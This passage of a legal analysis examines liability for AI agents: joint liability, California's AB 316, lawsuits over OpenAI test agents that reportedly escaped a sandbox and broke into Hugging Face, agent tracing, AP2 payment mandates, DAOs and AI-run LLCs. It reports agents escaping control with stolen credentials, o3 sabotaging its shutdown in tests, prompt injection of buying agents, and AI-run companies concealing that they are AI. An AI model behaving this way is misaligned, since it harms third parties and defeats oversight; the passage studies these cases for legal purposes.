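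| The defendants are jointly liable | $62,500 | $37,500 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Each defendant owes only its share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Under joint liability, the warehouse company can demand the whole $100,000 from either solvent defendant, which can then seek a contribution from the other. The table's figures apply if the court divides the missing $20,000 in proportion to the remaining shares, five to three. If each defendant owes only its own share, the warehouse company does not recover the missing $20,000.

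Joint liability is harsh on a wealthy defendant with a small share of the responsibility. If the retailer were also insolvent, the developer would owe $100,000 despite being only 30 percent responsible. But without joint liability, the victim would bear the shortfall. The victim had no say in which tool the buying agent used, whereas the retailer and developer could have chosen an insured supplier.

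Under English law and the new Product Liability Directive, defendants who caused the same damage are jointly liable. The rules vary among American states. In Texas, with some exceptions, a defendant is jointly liable only if it was more than 50 percent responsible, so at exactly 50 percent the retailer would owe $50,000. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair bills and lost earnings, but in most injury and property damage cases each defendant owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. The warehouse company's loss is economic, so in California it could recover the full $100,000 from the retailer.

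### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Under this law, the retailer in the warehouse case could not defend itself by saying that its agent decided to break in by itself.

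The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It does not make anyone strictly liable, so the warehouse company must still prove carelessness and causation. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. The retailer could therefore try to reduce its own share of the liability by blaming the tool supplier.

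The law bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but still lets them argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. The two defences may be hard to separate in practice, because the same logs and witnesses might support either. The retailer would have to explain how it had checked its agent's behaviour and why a reasonable company would not have expected a break-in, which would be difficult for a company that had tested nothing. The law thus mainly stops defendants from treating autonomy as an excuse in itself, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot in Canada.

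### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

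California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could attack computers, removed their safeguards during experiments, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

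According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Earlier cases involved the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). These incidents matter legally because AB 316 lets defendants dispute foreseeability, and a company finds it harder to call an escape unforeseeable after earlier ones.

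The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, rather than on ordinary negligence. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that everyone who relies on internet-connected computers now has to bear the cost of guarding against OpenAI's experiments.

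A public nuisance claim is useful to the state because the state does not have to prove what each victim lost, or which of the 700 agents did what. But courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply public nuisance to a drug company's marketing of opioids. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one private company did not interfere with any public right. The state would answer that the testing also threatened many other systems.

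Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

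According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), press coverage up to 17 November did not show that OpenAI had answered the complaint in court. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that most of the incidents were of low severity and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to other labs is a weak legal defence because a whole industry can be careless, and it may even suggest that the risk was well known. Evidence of stronger safeguards could help OpenAI more, because a court may then see less need to order changes.

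A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

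Neither case is likely to compensate Hugging Face, because the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages. Hugging Face could itself sue under the California computer crime statute that LASST relies on, which lets the owner of a computer system recover its losses. The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. LASST invokes AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but AB 316 does not remove the need to prove knowledge.

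LASST tries to prove OpenAI's knowledge in two ways. It alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, so a judge would have to decide whether a program can know something and whether that knowledge counts as OpenAI's. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness, which a judge could decide from emails, test reports and testimony, as in other cases against companies.

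## Tracing an agent's act to a person

A court can order a seller to repay the $20,000 only after the retailer has named the seller. If an AI agent took the order, the retailer may have only a chat log and a wallet address. It needs evidence that connects those records to a person or company and will persuade a judge even if that party denies involvement.

### Why AI agents are hard to identify

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service built on a GPT model, while a group of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. According to the records, an agent calling itself "Claude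 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

If the records of a harmful trade name Claude as the agent, that proves little, because any program can call itself Claude. A criminal might have used a GPT model to direct Qwen agents that misled a copy of Claude, or one of the agents might have made a mistake. Until someone works out which agent acted and who sent it, a court cannot consider whether that person was careless.

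Ordinary commercial software can cause the same confusion. Seller A's selling agent might run as fifty copies at once, pass stock questions to another company's model, and switch to a newer model halfway through a negotiation. If every copy works for Seller A, the retailer can sue Seller A without knowing which copy wrote the proposal. The confusion matters a great deal if the copies work for different people, or if one disappears before anyone saves its records. Arbel and colleagues add that people who run AI agents have a reason to keep them hard to trace, because a clear link to an agent could make them liable.

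### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean tying an AI agent's act to a human principal, and "thick identity" to mean identifying the agent itself as a distinct, lasting actor with stable, coherent goals. If Seller A runs two selling agents, thin identity ties both agents' acts to Seller A, while thick identity requires deciding whether the agents are two actors or two parts of one.

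Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will not be enough. A principal may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof. Even a solvent and careful principal often cannot predict what an agent will do, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. They compare this with a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for a murder by an employee but could not punish the employee, even though Walmart could rarely have prevented the murder and the employee could have chosen not to commit it. They conclude that the law should also be able to penalize AI agents directly, for instance by taking away their assets or permissions.

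A penalty deters only if it falls on the right actor. Suppose people always blame Anna for what her identical twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If both twins are happy when either succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and a court has to punish both. Similarly, fining one copy of a selling agent would achieve nothing if another copy kept the money and pursued the same goal.

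This argument is about deterrence, but the retailer mainly wants compensation, and thin identity is enough for that. The comparison with Walmart's employee also assumes that an AI agent has something to lose. A court can take the employee's savings or freedom, but an AI agent has neither. It could lose assets only if a legislature first let it control them, as it would in the proposed A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AIs.

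An agent's goals may also be unstable. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down the machine rather than the model, and several models resisted more when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. But if a few words in a prompt can change what a model pursues, it is hard to say which goals a penalty would target.

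### Identifiers and logs

Investigators can use an aircraft's registration number to find its operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with an instance could look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. This suits software that copies itself, because each copy can have its own identifier that leads to the same deployer.

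An identifier that anyone can type is no better than the build number in the homeowner's records, so it needs a digital signature, which is a code that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. If someone later changes a price in the message from $100 to $90, the check fails.

A signature does not show what led to the message, so courts also need logs. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests recording what an agent did, when and why, partly to help companies show that a user authorised it. But whoever keeps a log can lose or edit it, and it may disappear before a dispute reaches court. Visa's rules of October 2026 require order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026),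 a guide from a firm that handles disputed payments. An American buyer of goods usually has four years to sue, so the retailer should save its own copy of the negotiation.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed. In an open mandate, the user sets limits, including on spending, before leaving the agent to shop. In a closed mandate, the user or the agent approves one particular order.

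Suppose the retailer had used AP2 to buy 50 chairs for at most $5,000. An employee would have approved these limits on a screen that no language model controls. The buying agent would then have found a seller and completed the order alone. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the following records for such a purchase.

| Record | Signer | Contents | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
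| Open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment | The retailer, or the supplier of its agent | Permitted goods, sellers and amounts, and the buying agent's public key | The retailer approved these limits |
| Checkout | The seller | The items and the price | The seller agreed to supply this order |
| Closed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment | The buying agent | One order and one payment, tied to the seller's checkout | A program with the agent's key accepted this order |
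| Checkout receipt | The seller | Acceptance or an error | The seller completed or refused the sale |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | Success or an error | The processor made or refused the payment |

The closed mandates contain a hash of the checkout document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document, so nobody can attach the retailer's approval to a different order. The retailer must check the goods against the open mandate, and the payment firms must check the amount. They must reject any order that breaks a limit.

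These records would help settle the dispute over the $5,000 limit. If the seller received a signed limit with the order, it could not claim that the retailer added the limit later or that it was unaware of the limit.

The retailer would have to choose its limits carefully, though. AP2's cap applies to the payment, and its standard limits on the order cover only the sellers and the items. A $5,000 cap would block a $20,000 deposit, but it would allow a $4,000 deposit on a $60,000 order unless the mandate also fixed the number of chairs.

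It also matters whose key signed the open mandates. AP2 lets the agent's supplier sign after the user has approved the limits on the supplier's screen. The signature then proves only that the supplier vouched that the retailer had approved them. If the retailer denied approving the limits, the court would have to examine the supplier's records and perhaps question its staff.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the mandates and receipts as evidence of what each party saw, and leaves others to resolve disputes. It does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so an agent that subcontracts the search for chairs may leave a gap in the evidence. A seller's signature also does not establish who the seller is. A mandate lists the seller's name and perhaps a website, but unless someone has checked who holds the signing key, Seller C could sign a checkout as easily as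 Seller A could.

Valid signatures also cannot show that the user wanted the result. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight high risk in at least one type of set-up. No complete public deployment was available, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker often does not need to forge anything. For example, a false product description could persuade the buying agent to spend $4,900 on worthless chairs from a permitted seller, and every signature would be genuine. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they rely on the limits to contain the damage.

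Even without an attack, the limits cannot cover everything. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The signed record would show that the user had not forbidden this, but would not settle whether the user had authorised it.

Card networks have their own schemes. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a record linking a user's identity, instructions and purchase. Tracing is easier under these schemes because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity.

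An x402 payment alone proves less than an AP2 mandate, because the wallet's signature need not cover what was bought or anyone's name. The two systems can work together, and AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase paid for through x402.

### Registering AI agents under a legal person's name

A registry could link an AI agent to the person responsible for it. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes one with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds defined attributes and legal protections, to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that others can claim against, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read. The first level would help a retailer find a defendant, and the third might also help it collect what it is owed.

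In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave that permission. They call this the legal attribution gap.

Under AULA, each AI agent has an entry in a register that names at least one legal person behind it. The entry includes legal terms that software can apply, and the system checks the agent's acts against them as they happen. The terms can also refer to the legislation and court decisions in force at the time. If the retailer had registered its $5,000 limit, the system could have checked the $60,000 order against it before the order took effect. Whoever controls the registration could also withdraw the agent's authority.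 The proposal's term for this is a "legal kill switch".

Blycha and colleagues overstate the gap in one respect. The law on electronic contracts already attributes an order to whoever used the software, and Air Canada was held liable for what its chatbot said without any register. AULA would mainly make it easier to prove who used the software and what they allowed. It would also work better for rules that compare amounts, such as $60,000 against $5,000, than for standards such as reasonable care, which judges themselves disagree about.

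A dishonest seller has no reason to register, so Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered AI agents, and governments to make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. The limits they list for their design include participants outside the framework and liability that the common law would still impose. They leave a formal threat model and practical tests to future work.

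### Who bears an unauthorised payment

If an agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong person, the user may not need to trace anyone, because a bank might have to refund the money. In the United States, whether the bank must do so depends on how the agent paid.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). A consumer who reports the problem within two business days loses at most $50. The maximum rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

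As an exception, if a consumer gives someone a card or code, transfers that person makes with it count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Suppose a consumer gives a shopping service a debit card number and a $200 limit, and its agent spends $900. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the consumer, not the bank, bears the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says only that the consumer may be liable. It remains open whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under the exception. Regulators had issued no guidance on AI agents by November 2026, according to Chargeflow.

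The consumer would probably lose whatever the answer. If a company runs the agent, the consumer gave the card number to that company, which is a person. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, a court that treats it as a tool would say that the consumer made the transfer. The consumer has a better case if a stranger hijacks the agent with hidden text, because the consumer never gave the stranger the card number. Lande (2026) warns that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E, and hijacking is one way that could happen.

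Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That probably covers an agent that overspends. But consumers can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if they authorised the payment. The card issuer then credits the consumer, and the merchant usually bears the loss. According to Chargeflow, Visa's new rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of an agent's provider. The rules add no separate dispute procedure, and they cannot take away consumers' rights under federal law.

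The retailer is a business, so Regulation E does not protect it. If it had sent the deposit by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would apply, which lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

| Payment method | The agent exceeds its limit | The chairs never arrive |
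|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card | The consumer probably bears the loss | The card network's rules may allow a refund |
| Consumer's credit card | The consumer probably bears the loss | The consumer can dispute the charge |
| Business bank transfer | The business bears the loss if the bank followed the agreed procedure | The business has to claim against the seller |
| Stablecoins from the user's own wallet | The user bears the loss | The user has to claim against the seller |

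With stablecoins, there may be no bank or card issuer to ask. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that Regulation E places duties on firms that hold a consumer's account, or that issue a means of access and agree to provide transfers. When users keep their own keys, there may be no such firm. A blockchain also has no procedure for reversing a payment when goods do not arrive. Issuers of the major stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, but the retailer would normally need a court or the police to act before the seller moved the tokens.

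The Consumer Bankers Association expects that some AI agents may choose new payment systems because they are cheaper, leaving consumers with less protection. The concern is reasonable, although the association's members earn money from cards. An agent that saves its user $2 in fees on a $500 purchase may have given up the user's right to dispute the charge.

### Following the $20,000 deposit

If the chairs never arrive, the retailer can try to trace its payment to the seller. Each step depends on different evidence.

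1. **From the retailer to its buying agent.** The prompt, the agent's log and the account with its supplier show who deployed it. This link breaks if an employee set up the agent secretly or someone changed the log.
2. **From the buying agent to the wallet.** The log should contain the same payment as the blockchain. The link is weak if several agents share the wallet's key, and it breaks if a thief copied the key.
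3. **From the wallet to the seller's address.** The blockchain records this transfer permanently. The retailer still needs the chat log to show that the selling agent supplied the address.
4. **From the seller's address to an exchange.** Anyone can follow later transfers on the public ledger, but the trail may end if the seller mixes the tokens with other people's or moves them to another blockchain. An AI agent might also spend them directly on computing power and never exchange them for dollars.
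5. **From the exchange to a person.** Exchanges that follow money-laundering rules know their customers' names. This link breaks if the customer used a stolen identity, or if the exchange is in a country where the retailer cannot enforce a court order.

The retailer can also trace the software. The marketplace may know who registered the selling agent, and a hosting company may know who paid for its server. If the agent used a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to match the agent's messages to a customer's account. If the seller ran an open model on its own machine, no developer or hosting company has those records.

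Courts can help with both routes. American courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and demand records from third parties, and English courts have ordered cryptocurrency exchanges to disclose information about their customers. But lawyers and blockchain analysts could easily cost more than the $20,000 at stake.

With Seller A, the retailer doesn't need to do any of this work, because a solvent firm trading in its own name is easy to find. With Seller B, the retailer can trace the deposit to a registered company and still find only $1,000. With Seller C, tracing might lead to whoever started the agent or stop at an address that no known person controls.

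### The costs of making agents traceable

A system that traces every purchase to a person also records what that person buys. AP2 limits this by dividing the information. The seller sees the goods, the payment firms see the amount, and a court can use the shared hash to match the records later. A single registry or platform that held everything would be more convenient for claimants, but its operator or a government could look up who had bought a particular medicine or political book.

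Traceability can also exclude people. PayPal says trust in AP2 currently depends partly on curated lists of approved participants. Someone who runs an open model at home might never get on such a list, however well their agent behaved, and large companies could use the lists to keep out competitors. AP2 also supports a more open arrangement, where a user's bank or digital wallet confirms the user's approval. Sellers then do not need to know or trust the company that made the agent, so an open model can qualify on the same terms as a commercial one.

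Better evidence also makes stolen credentials more dangerous. If a thief signs an order with the retailer's key, the signature points to the retailer, which then has to persuade a court that someone else was responsible. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the risk. AP2's documentation recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last for one hour.

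The checks should therefore depend on the amount at risk. Verifying a person's identity for every tiny x402 payment would cost far more than the disputes it prevented, but a $20,000 deposit justifies more effort. The retailer could allow its agent to pay deposits only to sellers whose company registration and bank details an employee has checked. This rule would have stopped the payment to Seller C without any new law, but Seller B is a registered company and might have passed the check.

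## DAOs and companies with no human in charge

Tracing the deposit may lead the retailer to an organisation instead of a person. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds and spends funds by rules written in blockchain programs called smart contracts. People join by acquiring tokens, which usually carry votes, and members may never learn each other's names. A DAO that has not registered as a company anywhere has no directors or official address. Federal judges in California have allowed three lawsuits against DAOs to go ahead, although some founders hoped that having neither would put a DAO beyond the reach of courts.

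### One trading platform, two lawsuits

Two of the lawsuits concerned bZx, a set of smart contracts that let people borrow cryptocurrency and bet on its price. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded the company behind it, bZeroX. In August 2021 the company handed control to the holders of its voting tokens, who became bZx DAO and later Ooki DAO. The software kept running and charging fees. The founders believed the change would insulate the platform from regulators, according to allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023).

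That November, a hacker used a phishing email to get secret keys from a bZx developer and stole about $55 million. Customers who had lost about $1.7 million sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. Besides the DAO, they sued Bean, Kistner and several companies, including two investment firms that held the DAO's tokens, so they had defendants with known addresses.

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are a general partnership, even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. The law firm Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* reports that in March 2023 the court held that the complaint adequately alleged that the DAO was such a partnership. The token holders could vote on how to spend the DAO's funds and could share in its profits. The negligence claim therefore went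 ahead against the founders and the two investment firms. The judge dismissed the claim against two other companies because the complaint did not allege that they held tokens.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, brought the other case. In September 2022 it settled with bZeroX and the founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO for running an unlawful exchange that did not check customers' identities. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Four crypto firms and groups filed arguments with the court, and some argued that the DAO was not an entity that could be sued. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to serve the two founders as well, and then accepted that the DAO had received proper notice.

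Proskauer explains that this ruling depended on a finding that the CFTC had adequately described an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose without forming a company. That finding also largely settled whether the DAO could be liable, because the commodities statute applies to any "person" and defines that word to include associations.

Ooki DAO never responded, which Orrick regarded as a strategic decision. A court generally treats a defendant that doesn't respond as having admitted the facts in the complaint, so nobody tested the CFTC's evidence at trial. In June 2023 Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans. His order also covered the companies that hosted the DAO's website and registered its domain name, according to the CFTC (2023). So a court can act against a DAO's website even if no member cooperates,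 though the smart contracts stay on the blockchain.

The *Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is against Ooki DAO alone. It lets the CFTC collect from the DAO's funds, but the agency would need a separate judgment to take a voter's savings. In the settlement, however, the CFTC had treated the founders as personally responsible because they had voted with their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from voting on how a DAO is run.

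### How much involvement makes someone a partner

The third case came from a much smaller loss. Lido DAO pools its customers' ether and uses it to help validate transactions on Ethereum, which earns rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on the Gemini exchange in April and May 2023 and sold them at a loss in June, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024). He sued the DAO and four investment firms that had bought tokens from it, arguing that the tokens were securities that Lido should have registered.

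Lido DAO did not appear in court, but a related company called Dolphin CL did. The defence argued that Lido was autonomous software and not a legal entity, according to a case summary by the legal database Midpage. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. He kept three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case as alleged partners and dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures.

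Chhabria also held that Samuels could sue under the securities statute, although he had bought his tokens on an exchange and not from Lido. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) warns that the decision could greatly expand the liability of California's venture capital firms. One critic quoted by DL News said that under the ruling, even posting in a DAO's forum could make someone liable. That seems exaggerated, because Chhabria dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures even though the complaint said Lido had publicly called it a key strategic partner. But he decided only whether the allegations were sufficient, so the case does not establish how much a token holder must do to become a partner.

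Suppose the retailer bought its chairs from an unregistered DAO with forty active token holders and $6,000 in its treasury. If a court found that the DAO was a partnership, the retailer could take the $6,000 and seek the other $14,000 from any partner it had sued. Someone with one percent of the tokens might have to pay the full $14,000, then try to recover contributions from the other 39 members, known only by their wallet addresses. The members would have less protection from liability than shareholders of an ordinary company.

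A partnership or association cannot consist of software alone, however. If two people had launched Seller C to make money, a court could treat them as partners. If one person had, that person would be a sole trader who owed the whole debt. A court might even let the retailer serve its claim through the selling agent's chat window, the way the CFTC served Ooki DAO. But if no person or company is behind the agent, the claim has no defendant.

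### Wyoming's two answers

Wyoming has passed two laws that let DAO members avoid this unlimited liability. The first, from 2021, adapts the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. A DAO becomes an LLC by filing articles that declare it to be a DAO. It must give a public identifier for its smart contracts and keep a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers on its behalf.

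As first enacted, the law let founders choose between management by members and management by algorithm, as long as someone could update the smart contracts. Members of a DAO LLC have limited liability, so the retailer in the example could collect the $6,000 but not the remaining $14,000. But the retailer would know whom to sue and where to send the papers. The law also dissolves a DAO that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, which keeps abandoned organisations from staying on the register indefinitely.

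The second law took effect in July 2024 and created the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it or vote. It may run a business, but it must put the profits towards its purpose and cannot pay them out as dividends. The form could fit a DAO that maintains shared software, but not a group selling chairs for its members' profit.

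Neither law explicitly allows software to be a member. One program controlling 100 wallets would not meet the minimum for a DUNA, because the minimum applies to persons, not addresses. Registration also leaves practical problems. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, attributes the slow adoption of Wyoming's LLC form to the difficulty of deciding who signs the bank's forms and who is responsible in a lawsuit.

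### Bayern's company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern's claim that an owner can withdraw and leave an AI system in control of a company dates from 2014. It relies on an ordinary LLC, with no special statute for DAOs or AI, and the procedure has five steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides, within any limits that the founder sets.
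4. The person transfers the computers, the software rights and some money to the company.
5. The person withdraws, and the company has no members.

The AI system still has no rights. The company owns the money and signs the contracts, but because it must follow the system's decisions, the system can in effect buy, sell and sue through it. Bayern also pointed out that software can hold money in practice without a company, because a blockchain checks only for the right key. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites Bayern's suggestion that banks could let accounts deal with each other using only a passcode, with no person's name attached. An LLC can also make enforceable contracts and own things that a key cannot control, such as a warehouse.

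Others have since reached similar conclusions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

### Whether a court would accept it

Under the uniform LLC act, a model that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member and must then pay its debts and close. Bayern argues that the founder could write an operating agreement that keeps the company going without members, because the 90-day rule is not on the act's list of provisions that an agreement cannot change.

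That reply leaves it unclear whose agreement remains once the last member has gone, because the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Bayern's side can answer that the act also makes the agreement binding on the company itself, but judges would have to extend a rule written for companies with owners to a company that has none.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not read the LLC statutes as Bayern does. A rule about companies with no members looks like a way to give heirs and creditors time after the last owner dies, and the legislators who wrote it were not thinking about permanent control by software. Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts have no good reason to enforce an intention that legislators never expressed. LLC statutes are meant to let people arrange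 companies as they like, and lawyers often use them in ways the drafters did not expect.

Bayern also offers two alternatives in case a court insists that an LLC have a member. The founder could set up two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other before withdrawing, so that each has a member but neither has a human one. Or a person could remain as a member but give up all power over the company's decisions. A judge who rejected the memberless LLC as a trick would probably see the paired LLCs as a trick too. The passive member is much harder to object to, since many investors in ordinary companies never help run them.

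It makes little difference to the retailer which version Seller B uses, because its claim is against a company that has $1,000 either way. If the company has a passive member, though, a court can order that person to hand over records, and can sometimes make them pay the company's debts if they have abused the company. A founder who carelessly launched an agent likely to cheat its customers would still be liable for that carelessness after leaving the company.

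A company with no humans in it would also still need people for some tasks. A person normally signs the first filing. The company then needs a registered agent, and in many states it has to file regular reports, or the state can dissolve it. Firms sell registered-agent and filing services, and an AI system could order and pay for them online. Litigation is harder to automate. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines an AI agent suing a supplier that failed to deliver data it had paid for. If the agent did this through an LLC, American courts would generally require the company to hire a lawyer, as they would if the company were defending itself. Seller B might therefore lose the chair case simply because no lawyer appeared for it.

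No American court appears to have ruled on a company run by software, with no members. Bayern's reading of the text is plausible, but a business that relied on it would risk learning during a lawsuit that its company had dissolved years earlier. The version with a passive human member works well enough that few people would need to take that risk.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, agreed that Bayern's method could work but thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because they would have nobody in charge who feared prison. A company name would also help an AI system hide that it was an AI, since a supplier that receives an order from an LLC does not usually ask whether a human sent it.

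LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop software from running companies. American states earn money by registering companies that do business elsewhere. Delaware, with about a million residents, raises roughly $2 billion a year this way. A company can form in one state and trade in another, and the law of the state where it formed usually governs who controls it. If Ohio banned companies run by software, a founder could register in a more permissive state or move an existing company there. LoPucki added that American states often do not know who controls the companies on their registers, so they could not tell which ones to shut down.

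Some later events support the prediction. Tennessee and Utah passed their own DAO laws within two years of Wyoming's. Patibanda-Sanchez, who promotes a new legal entity for AI agents in the article written with Nay, is Delaware's Secretary of State. The competition also extends beyond the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cited *Sarcuni* as an example of existing law failing autonomous organisations when he promoted the country's bill for non-human corporations.

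But states can compete for companies and still keep some safeguards. Wyoming's DAO laws require members, and banks and marketplaces could refuse companies from a state with a reputation for sheltering fraud. A state also keeps its power over business done within its borders. Ohio could not rewrite a Wyoming company's operating agreement, but it could punish that company for defrauding an Ohio retailer. Companies run by software would find the banks' checks harder to escape than the states' rules, at least if they used dollars and not only cryptocurrency.

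### Manfred

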